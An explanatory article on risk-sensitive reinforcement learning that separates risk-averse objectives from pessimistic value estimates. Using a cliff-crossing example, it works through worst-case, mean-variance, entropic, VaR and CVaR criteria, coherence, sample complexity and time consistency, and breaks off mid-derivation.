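# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning and over-pessimism in value estimation

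## Values, risk and the two meanings of pessimism

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error, guided only by numerical rewards. Most methods aim for the highest average reward. But García and Fernández (2015) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even an agent with the best possible average may do badly in some cases. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning therefore replaces the average with a criterion that also accounts for how much results vary. Such a criterion can favour risk-taking. In *Policy Newton methods for Distortion Riskmetrics*, Pachal, Maniyar and Prashanth (2025) trained agents that sought risk and earned more on average as a result. More often, researchers want an agent that avoids bad outcomes.

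An agent can take this caution too far by giving bad outcomes too much weight or by predicting worse results than its actions would bring. Either way, it may refuse to act, abandon a task it could have finished, or accept a sure loss now to avoid a larger but unlikely one. Researchers call both faults pessimism, but the two have different causes and remedies.

### States, actions, returns and values

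Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, model the problem as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. The environment's behaviour is described by p(s′, r | s, a), the probability of moving to state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that matters for the future. The agent's policy, π, assigns a probability to each action in each state.

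The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, with later rewards usually counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1 to the return. Discounting also keeps the return finite in tasks that never end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Many tasks do end, and one run from start to finish is called an episode. In such tasks γ can be 1, which means no discounting.

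Because both the environment and the policy may involve chance, the same policy can produce a different return in every episode. The action value qπ(s, a) is the average return, weighted by probability, of an agent that takes action a in state s and follows policy π from then on. Action values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation, on which nearly every method in the field depends:

qπ(s, a) = Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) qπ(s′, a′) ]

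The outer sum runs over all next states and rewards, and the inner one over all next actions. In words, the value of an action equals the average of its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever the policy does next. For the best possible policy the inner average gives way to a maximum:

q∗(s, a) = Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ max q∗(s′, a′) ]

An agent that knew q∗ could act optimally without planning by taking the action with the highest value in each state, which is called the greedy action. García and Fernández describe this approach as risk-neutral because it considers only the average return and ignores the rest of the return's distribution, including its variance. Risk-averse methods still compute values recursively, but they change what the agent computes from the distribution.

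### Q-learning and SARSA

An agent that has to learn usually does not know the probabilities p. It keeps a table of estimates, Q(s, a), and corrects one entry after every step. Two rules for doing this recur throughout the subject. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, uses

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + η [ R + γ max Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A) ]

and SARSA uses

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + η [ R + γ Q(S′, A′) − Q(S, A) ]

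Here S and A are the previous state and action, R is the reward, S′ is the new state, and A′ is the action the agent actually takes there. SARSA is named after these five symbols. The step size η, which most textbooks write as α, sets how far the old estimate moves toward the target, which is R plus the discounted value of the next state-action pair.

Q-learning and SARSA both need the agent to keep trying actions that currently look inferior, because it cannot correct its estimate for an action it never takes. A common method is ε-greedy choice, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and the greedy one otherwise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents both methods as short programs with the same ε-greedy routine. The important difference is that Q-learning's target uses the value of the greedy next action, while SARSA's uses the value of the next action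 selected, even if it was chosen at random.

That difference determines which values each table approaches. Q-learning's estimates approach q∗ whatever policy produces the experience, provided that the agent keeps visiting every state and action. SARSA's estimates approach the values of the policy in use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that under an ε-greedy policy that keeps exploring, SARSA therefore converges to the values of that policy and not to q∗. A third method, Expected Sarsa, averages over the possible next actions instead of using the one drawn. Sutton and Barto note that it is exactly Q-learning if that average is computed for the greedy policy.

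### The cliff-walking grid

Sutton and Barto's textbook illustrates the contrast with a small grid that has since become a standard test. The version in Gymnasium, a software library of such environments, has 4 rows and 12 columns. According to its *Cliff Walking* page, the agent starts in the bottom-left cell and has to reach the bottom-right one, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Each move earns −1, except that a move into the cliff earns −100 and returns the agent to the start without ending the episode. By default, the agent always moves in the direction it chooses, but an optional slippery setting sometimes sends it sideways. The textbook's version has no discounting.

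The shortest route goes up one cell, along the edge of the cliff for eleven moves, and down to the goal. It takes 13 moves, for a return of −13. A path one row higher takes 15 moves, and the path along the top row takes 17.

Sutton and Barto ran both methods with ε = 0.1. Q-learning learned the values of the route along the edge, but its agent occasionally fell off because one action in ten was random. SARSA settled on a longer path through the upper part of the grid. While both were still exploring, SARSA collected more reward per episode, even though Q-learning had learned the better route.

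A calculation for a single column shows how this comes about. Take the edge cell five moves short of the goal, and suppose that the table already holds the correct values for an agent that never explores. Moving right is worth −5, moving up or left −7, and stepping down −113 (the fall, followed by 13 moves from the start). Q-learning uses the best of these and rates the cell at −5. SARSA's target includes the random moves. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, the agent goes right with probability 0.925 and takes each of the others with probability 0.025, so the average is

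0.925 × (−5) + 0.05 × (−7) + 0.025 × (−113) = −7.8

The cell directly above is one move farther from the goal, but no single slip from it can reach the cliff. Its value is −6 under Q-learning, compared with −5 for the edge cell. The same averaging for SARSA gives −6.1, compared with −7.8 for the edge cell, so SARSA's values favor the higher row while Q-learning's favor the edge. Along the whole edge route, the agent stands next to the cliff in eleven cells, counting the start, and has a 2.5% chance of falling from each, which gives roughly a 24% chance of at least one fall on the way across.

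SARSA maximises the plain average return, so its detour is not risk aversion, even though the route is usually called the "safe" path. It takes the detour because the average is for an agent that takes a random action one step in ten, and the edge is a poor route for such an agent. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), which obtains the same contrast with ε = 0.3, adds that researchers often train a Q-learning agent with exploration and then evaluate it with exploration switched off. Under that evaluation, the edge route is better. Sutton and Barto observe that if ε shrank gradually to zero, both methods would end up at the edge.

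A truly risk-averse agent would also have no reason to avoid the edge once exploration has stopped. On the default grid, the edge route then returns −13 every time, so its average, its worst tenth and its single worst case are all −13. No measure of risk can rank a certain −15 above a certain −13. An agent that still keeps away must have wrong values or be allowing for random moves it no longer makes. To study risk aversion on a cliff, experimenters need moves whose outcomes are random even without exploration. The stochastic cliff world has such moves, and according to García and Fernández, Gaskett found "extreme pessimism" in a worst-case learner there in 2003.

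### Chance and ignorance

*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) uses the customary terms for two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment. An agent that knows the exact probability of slipping on a floor still cannot know whether it will slip next time. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, as with a floor nobody has walked on, and the agent could reduce it by learning more.

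Rigter and colleagues give an example in which both occur. Each episode consists of one action, a number on a line, followed by one reward. The learner fits several neural networks to a fixed set of past trials and uses their disagreement as a measure of its ignorance. If it ranks actions by predicted average reward, it picks 1, which lies outside the range of the data, so the networks are extrapolating. Among the actions that appear in the data, 0.4 has the highest average. If the learner instead ranks actions by the average of the worst 10% of predicted outcomes, it rejects 1 because the networks disagree about it, and it prefers −0.35 to 0.4 because the rewards at 0.4 vary a great deal. More trials near 1 would resolve the networks' disagreement there, but the rewards at 0.4 would still vary however many trials the learner had.

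More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which every training example comes from one place and the question concerns another. No number of further examples from the first place reduces the uncertainty, but a single observation from the second removes it. Similarly, an agent learning from records may learn nothing about an action missing from them, even from a million more entries about familiar actions. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that researchers have given the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty too many meanings. The rough division is still good enough to distinguish an agent that dislikes a known gamble from one that has too little evidence.

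### An averse objective and a low estimate

In one sense, pessimism is part of the objective, which the agent's designers have set to weight bad returns more heavily than their probability warrants. García and Fernández reproduce an example of Heger's with two policies. One returns 311 on average but can return as little as 44. The other returns 310 every time. (Both figures leave out a small discounted term that the two policies share.) A risk-neutral agent picks the first. An agent that judges a policy by its lowest possible return picks the second, which lowers the average return by 1 but raises the lowest possible return by 266. This choice involves no error about either policy, and the agent would make it even if it had every probability exactly right.

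In the other sense of pessimism, the agent may care only about the average, but its estimate is below the true value, either by mistake or on purpose. Suppose a log contains 1,600 trials of action A, with an average reward of 5, and 4 trials of action B, with an average of 6. A learner that cannot run new trials has good reason to distrust B's average, since it rests on only four results. It might subtract a safety margin of 4/√n from each average, where n is the number of trials. A then scores 4.9 and B scores 4, so the learner picks A. With 1,600 trials and the same average, B would score 5.9 and be chosen. This pessimism fades as evidence accumulates, but Heger's figure of 44 would not change with more data.

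A designer can use both kinds of pessimism, and recent work on learning from fixed data does so explicitly. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) studies problems with a single decision per episode. The user first chooses a measure of risk as the objective. The method then estimates the distribution of rewards each policy would produce, calculates a lower confidence bound on the chosen measure, and selects the policy with the highest bound. Where the logged data could never contain a policy's preferred action, one version of the estimator substitutes the worst possible reward. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies sequences of decisions. One function in its framework sets the attitude to risk, and the simplest form of that function gives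 the ordinary average. Even then, the learning procedure remains pessimistic about scarce data, so an agent can be pessimistic in its estimates without being risk-averse.

Other papers do not separate the two meanings. *DROP* (2024), for instance, describes pessimism as lowering the value used for decisions and, a few lines later, as greater sensitivity to risk. This is partly understandable, because risk from chance and risk from ignorance do not have to be handled separately, although *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 paper on model uncertainty, observes that researchers have typically used different mechanisms for them. Rigter and colleagues deliberately apply one risk measure to both, so that a single risk-averse objective also serves as a safety margin. Even with a method like theirs, one can still ask whether unlimited relevant data would raise a particular low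 value.

Risk-averse objectives also cause confusion because they produce low values without any underestimation. Under the worst-case criterion, the correct value of Heger's first policy is 44, which looks like an error only when compared with the average of 311. An estimate is too low only if it is below the true value under the same objective.

### When caution becomes over-pessimism

Over-pessimism, in either sense, is pessimism strong enough to make the agent do worse on the outcomes its designers care about. An objective is over-pessimistic when it weights bad returns more heavily than the designers would endorse after seeing the results. For example, if one policy returns 100 except for a one-in-a-million chance of 0, and another always returns 1, the worst-case criterion selects the second. Someone might accept that choice if a 0 meant a death, but hardly anyone would accept it for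 a robot that sorts parcels. The agent's values are accurate in both settings, so the remedy is a milder objective rather than more data.

An error in a value estimate matters when it changes the agent's choice. If a learner undervalues every action in a state by the same amount, the greedy action stays the same, so the harm comes from uneven errors. In the example of A and B, if B is truly worth 6, the safety margin makes the agent lose one point on every decision, which a smaller margin or a few more trials would recover. If B is worth 3, the same margin prevents a loss of two points each time. A designer therefore has to judge a margin by how it performs across the range of datasets the learner is likely to meet, not by one choice.

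A lower average return does not by itself show that a policy is over-pessimistic. Wan and colleagues mention a clinician who prefers a treatment with slightly lower average efficacy because its results vary much less, which reduces the risk of severe adverse events. Her choice would be over-pessimistic if the cautious treatment led to as many severe events as the alternative, or if it prevented so few that neither she nor her patients would have accepted the lower average efficacy.

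## How risk-averse objectives are defined

A risk-averse objective reduces the distribution of returns a policy might produce to a single number, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest number. Commonly used objectives differ in which parts of the distribution they use and how heavily they weight low returns, so two of them can rank the same pair of policies in opposite orders.

An invented cliff crossing will serve to compare them. The ground is slippery, each move costs 1, and there is a time limit. The edge route returns −13 with probability 0.97 and −110 otherwise. The detour returns −17 with probability 0.995 and −110 otherwise. If the agent stays put until time runs out, it gets −30 for certain. Write G for the return of the whole episode and E[G] for its average. The edge route's average is

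0.97 × (−13) + 0.03 × (−110) = −15.91

and the detour's is −17.47, so a risk-neutral agent takes the edge. Its designers might prefer either route, depending on how much they mind a fall. They would hardly want the agent to stay put, since it then never reaches the goal and does far worse than either route's average. With each objective, then, it matters how strong the aversion has to be before the agent stops crossing.

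### The worst case

The worst-case criterion, also called minimax, values a policy at the lowest return it could produce:

value of π = min G, over every outcome possible under π

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this criterion to a field that had judged policies almost entirely by their averages. He thought averages could be "treacherous". He worked with costs, so his agent minimises the largest possible discounted cost. In his three-state example, described earlier, a worst-case agent chooses the certain 310 over the risky policy, which averages 311 but can return 44. It would make the same choice if the risky policy averaged 3,000 and could still return 44, because it ignores averages.

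The criterion needs only a list of possible outcomes, not their probabilities, and it guarantees a minimum return. But it therefore ignores how likely the worst outcome is. On the cliff, both routes have a value of −110 and staying put has a value of −30, so the agent stays put. If staying put were not an option, the criterion would rank the two routes equally, although a fall is six times as likely on the edge. Making the detour a thousand times safer would not change the detour's value either. García and Fernández describe the criterion as too restrictive for this reason. They also report an early fix by Heger himself, which ignores returns so low that they occur with a probability below a chosen α.

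### The worst case over a set of models

A related criterion is meant for an agent that does not know the probabilities exactly. The designer specifies a set P of transition models that might be true, and the agent solves

max over π of min over p in P of E[G], computed with π and p

Within each model the agent still takes a plain average over outcomes, so a known chance of falling gets no extra weight. The agent is pessimistic only about which model is true, whereas under Heger's criterion it is pessimistic about the outcomes of chance.

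Suppose the agent knows only that the probability of a fall is between 1% and 8% on the edge and between 0.1% and 2% on the detour. Under the worst models, the averages are −20.76 for the edge and −18.86 for the detour, so the agent takes the detour. More data would narrow the ranges, and the agent might then choose the edge again. But the choice is sensible only if the set P is. If P allows a fall probability above 14% on the detour and above 17.5% on the edge, the agent stays put. If P allows every fall probability from 0 to 1, the criterion gives the same values as Heger's.

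### Mean minus variance

A criterion that finance has used since Markowitz's work of 1952 subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average:

E[G] − λ Var[G]

A larger λ makes the agent more risk-averse. The variance is 273.8 for the edge, 43.0 for the detour and 0 for staying put. The agent takes the edge when λ is below about 0.007, takes the detour when λ is between about 0.007 and 0.29, and stays put when λ is higher.

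The formula is easy to explain because it uses two familiar quantities, but variance is a poor measure of danger because it counts an unexpectedly good return as heavily as an unexpectedly bad one. Suppose that an agent staying put had a one-in-ten chance of a rescue that raised its return from −30 to −10. The average would rise to −28, but the variance would rise from 0 to 36. With λ = 0.1, the value would fall from −30 to −31.6, so the agent would turn down the chance of rescue even though it could not lower the return. García and Fernández also note that variance can understate rare and severe losses, and that finding the best policy for this criterion is NP-hard in general, which means that no efficient method is known and probably none exists.

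Castro and colleagues ran a portfolio experiment with the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return by its standard deviation. One of the assets carried some risk of default. The policy trained on the Sharpe ratio almost never bought it, and the researchers suggested using other risk measures instead.

### Entropic risk

Entropic risk, which Howard and Matheson introduced to sequential decisions in 1972, passes the return through an exponential function before averaging:

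(1/β) log E[exp(βG)]

In this form a negative β makes the agent risk-averse and a positive β makes it risk-seeking. Other papers put a minus sign in front of β, which reverses the meaning. The logarithm converts the result back into units of return. A certain return of −30 has an entropic value of −30, and the value of a gamble is the certain return the agent would regard as equally good. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) point out in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that the value tends to the minimum return as β goes to −∞, to the mean return as β goes to 0, and to the maximum return as β goes to +∞.

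With β = −0.1, an edge crossing without a fall contributes exp(1.3), or about 3.67, and a fall contributes exp(11), or about 59,874. The average is

0.97 × 3.67 + 0.03 × 59,874 ≈ 1,800

For the edge, almost all of the expected exponential comes from the 3% of crossings that end in a fall. Taking its logarithm and dividing by −0.1 gives −74.95. The same steps give the detour a higher value, −57.20, so the agent stays on the detour.

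For small β there is a simpler way to read the formula. García and Fernández give the expansion

(1/β) log E[exp(βG)] = E[G] + (β/2) Var[G] + smaller terms

which makes entropic risk look like another version of mean minus variance. Delétang and colleagues show that the match is exact when returns follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. Cliffs do not produce such returns. At β = −0.1 the two leading terms give −29.60 for the edge and −19.62 for the detour, so an agent relying on them would take the detour, while the full formula keeps it at the start. What has to be small is β multiplied by the spread of the returns, and here that product is nearly 10.

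There is another way to see where the pessimism comes from. The entropic value of a gamble equals the lowest result an imaginary opponent could produce by changing the probabilities from p to q, if the opponent had to pay for the change:

min over q of E_q[G] + (1/|β|) KL(q‖p)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from p. On the edge at β = −0.1, the opponent raises the probability of a fall from 3% to 99.8%. The average under those probabilities is about −109.8, and adding the opponent's penalty of 34.85 gives the −74.95 found above. Delétang and colleagues therefore interpret the size of β as the degree of distrust in the stated probabilities.

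Unlike the worst case, entropic risk distinguishes between the two routes and takes every outcome into account. It also works well with step-by-step planning, which the next section covers. Its main practical weakness is that the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. At β = −0.01, the agent takes the detour by a margin of only 0.03. If an engineer changed only the units, multiplying every reward by 10 without adjusting β, the values would be −749.5 for the edge, −572.0 for the detour and −300 for staying put, and the agent would stop crossing.

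### Value at risk and CVaR

Two measures from finance avoid this dependence on units by setting the aversion as a fraction of outcomes. Value at risk, or VaR, at level α is the return that marks off the worst fraction α:

VaR_α = the smallest z for which the probability of G ≤ z is at least α

At α = 0.1, the edge has a VaR of −13, because falls make up only 3% of outcomes and the tenth percentile is an ordinary crossing. The detour has −17 and staying put has −30, so an agent using VaR at 0.1 takes the edge. VaR is easy to state and ignores very rare outcomes, as Heger's repair was meant to do. But it also ignores how bad the outcomes below the chosen percentile are. If a fall returned −1,000,000, the edge's VaR at 0.1 would still be −13. VaR also jumps as α changes. At 0.01, the edge's VaR drops to −110, so the agent takes the detour. At 0.005, the detour's VaR drops to −110 too, so the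 agent stays put.

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, averages the outcomes beyond the mark. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, define it as the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α:

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫ VaR_u du, from u = 0 to u = α

For α = 0.1 on the edge, the worst tenth consists of the 3% of crossings that end in a fall and another 7% that do not:

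[0.03 × (−110) + 0.07 × (−13)] / 0.1 = −42.1

The worst tenth of outcomes on the detour averages −21.65, so the agent takes the detour. For α = 0.01, the worst hundredth of outcomes on the edge are all falls, which gives a value of −110. On the detour, half are falls and half are ordinary crossings, which gives −63.5, so the agent stays put.

Godbout and Durand give an equivalent form of CVaR in which an imaginary opponent may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, provided the probabilities still add up to 1. With α = 0.1, a 3% chance of falling becomes 30%, and 0.3 × (−110) + 0.7 × (−13) is again −42.1. This form makes α easier to choose, since a designer who sets it to 0.01 makes the agent treat a disaster as up to a hundred times as likely as it is. At α = 1, the opponent cannot change the probabilities, so CVaR is the average. As α approaches 0, CVaR becomes the worst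 case.

Godbout and Durand note that CVaR is considered a gold standard in banking regulation. Its weakness is that it ignores all returns above the worst fraction α. Whenever a disaster is more likely than α, CVaR equals the return from that disaster, so the agent has no reason to consider what it could gain. For example, at α = 0.01 the edge has a value of −110 whether an ordinary crossing returns −13 or +1,000.

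The following table collects the values.

| Objective | Edge | Detour | Staying put | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −15.91 | −17.47 | −30 | Edge |
| Mean minus variance, λ = 0.1 | −43.29 | −21.77 | −30 | Detour |
| Entropic, β = −0.01 | −17.80 | −17.76 | −30 | Detour |
| Entropic, β = −0.1 | −74.95 | −57.20 | −30 | Staying put |
| VaR, α = 0.1 | −13 | −17 | −30 | Edge |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | −42.1 | −21.65 | −30 | Detour |
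| CVaR, α = 0.01 | −110 | −63.5 | −30 | Staying put |
| Worst case | −110 | −110 | −30 | Staying put |

The parameters are hard to compare by eye. The agent stops crossing at a β of about −0.058, so even −0.1, which looks mild, is enough to stop it. With CVaR, it stops when α falls below about 0.036. A designer who picks a round number for either parameter without working out a case like this could easily end up with an agent that never moves.

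### Average return under a constraint

The objectives so far blend risk and reward into one number. The constrained approach keeps them apart:

maximise E[G] subject to h ≤ c

Here h is a measure of danger and c is a limit that the designer sets. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki define h as the probability of ever entering an error state, such as a crash. In the cliff example, a limit of 5% allows the edge. A limit of 1% allows only the detour and staying put, and the detour has the higher average return. A limit of 0.1% allows only staying put.

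García and Fernández describe other choices of h. Castro and colleagues limited the variance of the return. Moldovan and Abbeel required that the agent be able, with a chosen probability, to get back to where it started, which rules out irreversible mistakes. Abe and colleagues used legal, business and resource constraints in a tax collection system that New York State deployed.

People can discuss a constraint in ordinary terms. A safety regulator can judge whether a 1% chance of a fall is acceptable, but can hardly judge whether β = −0.1 is. The limit is difficult to choose, however. A limit of 0.5% allows the detour, while a limit of 0.49% forbids it and lowers the average return from −17.47 to −30 to avoid one fall in 200 crossings. If the agent could not stay put, a strict enough limit would rule out every policy. García and Fernández also point out that an agent that has to learn the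 probability of an error must make that error repeatedly.

Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm handles the constraint by combining the value function and the risk in a weighted sum. This is equivalent to adding an extra penalty for each fall, and the size of that penalty shows how much risk aversion a given choice implies. On the cliff, the agent switches from the edge to the detour at an extra penalty of about 62, and stays put at about 2,507. An agent that maximizes its average return should therefore stay put only if the true penalty for a fall is about 2,600, rather than the 110 in the reward function. Designers who would reject the 2,600 figure should regard an agent that stays put as over-pessimistic, whichever formula produced its choice.

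### What makes a measure coherent

Because there are so many candidate risk measures, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) asked in *Coherent Measures of Risk* what properties any reasonable measure should satisfy. They proposed four and called a measure coherent if it has them all. Finance usually applies these properties to losses. *Coherent measurement of factor risks* restates them for gains, which suits reinforcement learning returns better.

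An objective is monotonic if it values one policy at least as highly as another whenever the first returns at least as much in every circumstance. The example of the agent that turned down a chance of rescue shows that mean minus variance is not monotonic. The standard deviation alone is not monotonic either, according to *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), a textbook for actuaries.

Translation invariance means that adding a constant to every return adds the same constant to the value. The standard deviation lacks this property because adding a constant leaves it unchanged. The mean minus the standard deviation is translation invariant, but it is still not monotone.

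Positive homogeneity means that multiplying every return by a positive factor multiplies the value by the same factor. Entropic risk does not have this property, so it depends on the units used, as described above.

The fourth property is that the value of two gambles taken together should be at least the sum of their separate values, since bad luck in one may coincide with good luck in the other. The inequality is reversed for losses, which is why the property is called subadditivity. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) describes it as the principle that diversification reduces risk. VaR violates it. Suppose a robot makes two independent crossings by the edge. At α = 0.05, each crossing has a VaR of −13, for a sum of −26. But the probability of at least one fall in two crossings is 5.9%, which is above 5%, so the VaR of the combined return is −123. CVaR at the same level is −71.2 for each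 crossing and −124.7 for the pair, which is higher than the sum of −142.4, as the property requires. Acerbi and Tasche proved that CVaR satisfies all four properties in general.

Artzner and colleagues also showed that every coherent measure can be built from scenarios. For returns, the value is the lowest average over some set of probability distributions. The set contains only the true distribution for the risk-neutral average, every reweighting of it by a factor of up to 1/α for CVaR, and every distribution over the possible outcomes for the worst case. The criterion that uses a set of models is already defined this way.

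A coherent risk measure can still be over-pessimistic. The worst-case measure is coherent, yet it keeps the agent at the start in the cliff example. Entropic risk with β = −0.01 sends the agent across by a sensible route, even though it is not coherent. The four properties of coherence rule out some inconsistent choices, such as turning down a free improvement or reversing a choice when the units change, but they don't determine how much weight a rare disaster should get.

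### Reweighting prediction errors

Q-learning and SARSA can estimate averages one sample at a time. Entropic risk is harder, because the logarithm stands outside the average, and a single sample does not give an unbiased estimate of the logarithm of an average. Mihatsch and Neuneier responded in 2002 by changing the learning rule instead of the objective. With v as the estimate, x as the new target and η as the step size, their rule is

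v ← v + η (1 − κ)(x − v) when x is at least v

v ← v + η (1 + κ)(x − v) when x is below v

The parameter κ lies between −1 and 1. When κ is positive, worse-than-expected outcomes move the estimate more than better-than-expected ones do, so the estimate settles below the average. When κ is 0, the rule is the ordinary one.

Their method reweights at every step, because x is the reward for one step plus the discounted value of the next state. The rule can also be applied to whole-episode returns, which makes it comparable with the other objectives. The estimate settles where the weighted negative and positive errors balance. With κ = 0.5, the estimate is −21.2 for the edge and −18.4 for the detour, so the agent takes the detour. With κ = 0.9, the values are −48.9 and −25.1, and the agent still crosses. With κ = 0.99, they are −96.4 and −63.5, and it stays put. The switch from crossing to staying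 put happens at about κ = 0.94.

García and Fernández say that the rule has the same limiting behaviour as exponential utility, while Delétang and colleagues say that it has no formal correspondence to entropic risk. The two statements are compatible. Both methods run from the average to the worst case as the aversion grows, but no general formula converts a given κ into a β. Delétang and colleagues propose a rule that comes closer. It replaces the sudden switch between 1 − κ and 1 + κ with a smooth curve:

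v ← v + 2η σ(x − v)(x − v), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βz))

They prove that this estimate converges exactly to the entropic value for Gaussian targets. They have no such guarantee for other distributions, including the cliff's, and they warn that a large β slows learning because the estimate then depends on the tail.

García and Fernández raise a broader objection to methods that build caution into the values. The agent's table no longer contains the average returns, so neither the agent nor its designers can look up how much average return is lost to caution. If the setting turns out to be too risk-averse, the designers cannot simply apply a milder one to the old table.

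### How much data an entropic objective needs

The difficulty of estimating entropic risk is not only a matter of finding the right learning rule. In a result first released in 2025, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, proved that no method can escape it in the worst case. They assume rewards between 0 and 1 and a simulator that the learner can query for any state and action, and they apply entropic risk at every step rather than once to the whole return. With S states, A actions and a permitted error of ε, they show that some problems require at least on the order of

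SA / (ε² β²) × exp(|β| / (1 − γ))

samples, leaving out logarithmic factors. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. For a risk-neutral learner, the number of samples grows only with the cube of the effective horizon.

With |β| = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 2.7 when γ = 0.9 and about 22,000 when γ = 0.99. Doubling either |β| or the horizon then raises it to about 485 million. The bound also applies to risk-seeking agents, so the growth comes from the exponential weighting of extreme returns, whether high or low.

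Mortensen and Talebi also gave an algorithm that succeeds in every such problem, but their guarantee had 2|β| in the exponent where the lower bound has |β|. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) analysed the same algorithm more closely and removed the factor of 2, so the exponential growth in the guarantee now matches that in the lower bound.

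Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, found the same pattern for an entropic objective applied once to the return of a whole episode. Their learner has no simulator and has to play complete episodes. Their exponent contains the largest total reward any episode could yield instead of the horizon, and that reward is often much smaller. To prove their lower bound, they construct a problem in which one action, at one place and one time, is slightly better than the alternatives. For a risk-averse agent, they make failure rare, with a probability of about exp(−|β|H), where H is the number of steps. The problem is hard because failures that rare still affect the entropic value, and the learner has to see enough of them to notice that one action produces fewer.

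In the cliff example, a risk-neutral agent prefers the detour to staying put as long as the probability of a fall is below 14%, and a few dozen crossings would usually be enough to establish this. At β = −0.1, the probability has to be below about 1 in 4,100, which takes tens of thousands of crossings to establish. If a fall returned −210 instead of −110, this threshold would be about 1 in 90 million.

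*Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) proves that exponential dependence on the effective horizon is also unavoidable when learning from a fixed dataset. An offline learner also cannot collect failures that are missing from its data. Suppose it has records of 100 detour crossings. There is a 61% chance that none of them includes a fall, in which case a learner that treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities values the detour at −17 and crosses. If the records include one fall, the estimate at β = −0.1 is −64 and the agent stays put. The true value is −57.20, so the first estimate is far too high and the second somewhat too low. The same fall would change a risk-neutral estimate by less than a point.

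## Applying risk aversion to the whole episode or at every step

The objectives in the previous section apply to the return of a complete crossing, but an agent chooses one action at a time, so its designer has to decide where to apply the risk measure. A static risk measure is applied once, to the return of the whole episode. A nested risk measure is applied at every step, to the risk-adjusted value of the next state. The two approaches give the same result for the plain average but differ for almost any risk-averse measure, and the nested version can be far more pessimistic at the same parameter value.

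### A plan the agent abandons midway

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) uses a small decision problem to show the difficulty. An agent using CVaR with α = 0.1 starts in state A. Going left returns −4 for certain. Going right returns 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to state B. In B, going right returns 0 for certain, while going left returns 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

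Seen from A, the worst tenth of what can happen after going right is the visit to B. If the agent plans to go right again in B, that tenth averages 0. If it plans to go left in B, the average is

[0.01 × (−2) + 0.09 × 1] / 0.1 = 0.7

so the best plan is right, then left. But suppose the agent does land in B and applies the same α to what remains. The worst tenth of going left is now the −2, which is worse than a certain 0, so it goes right. Gagne and Dayan call this rule fixed CVaR, because α stays at 0.1 throughout. The agent planned a policy worth 0.7 and carried out one worth 0, by the standard it held at the start. It lacks time consistency, the property that a plan judged best at the start is still judged best later on.

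The agent has every probability right at both points. Viewed from A, landing in B makes up the entire worst tenth of outcomes that α selects, so the agent gives bad outcomes within B no extra weight and prefers going left, which has the better average there (0.7 against 0). Once in B, the agent applies α again and considers only the worst tenth of the outcomes from that point.

This is also why CVaR does not fit the Bellman equation, which uses one number per state and computes the value of A from the values of the states after it. This works for averages because the average return from A is an average of the average returns from those later states. But computing A's CVaR at α = 0.1 requires B's CVaR at α = 1. If the agent had landed in B with probability 0.2, it would have required B's CVaR at α = 0.5. The right number for B depends on how the agent got there, and the right action may too.

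Most other risk measures have the same problem. In *Distributional Deep Hedging*, Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis (2026) examined seven ways for a trader to value the final profit and loss, including CVaR and mixtures of CVaRs. Only the average and entropic risk allowed a Bellman equation based solely on market conditions and current holdings, while the other five also needed the profit or loss so far.

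The limits are tighter still when the uncertainty concerns the model. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) treats the transition probabilities as unknown and applies a risk measure to the average return across possible models. It proves that if the measure depends only on the distribution of results and never ranks a better result lower, an ordinary Bellman equation is possible only for the worst case, the best case and the average. This excludes entropic risk too.

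### Why entropic risk is the exception

When chance comes from the environment and the model is known, entropic risk works because an exponential turns sums into products. If r is the next reward and G′ the return after it, then

exp(β(r + G′)) = exp(βr) × exp(βG′)

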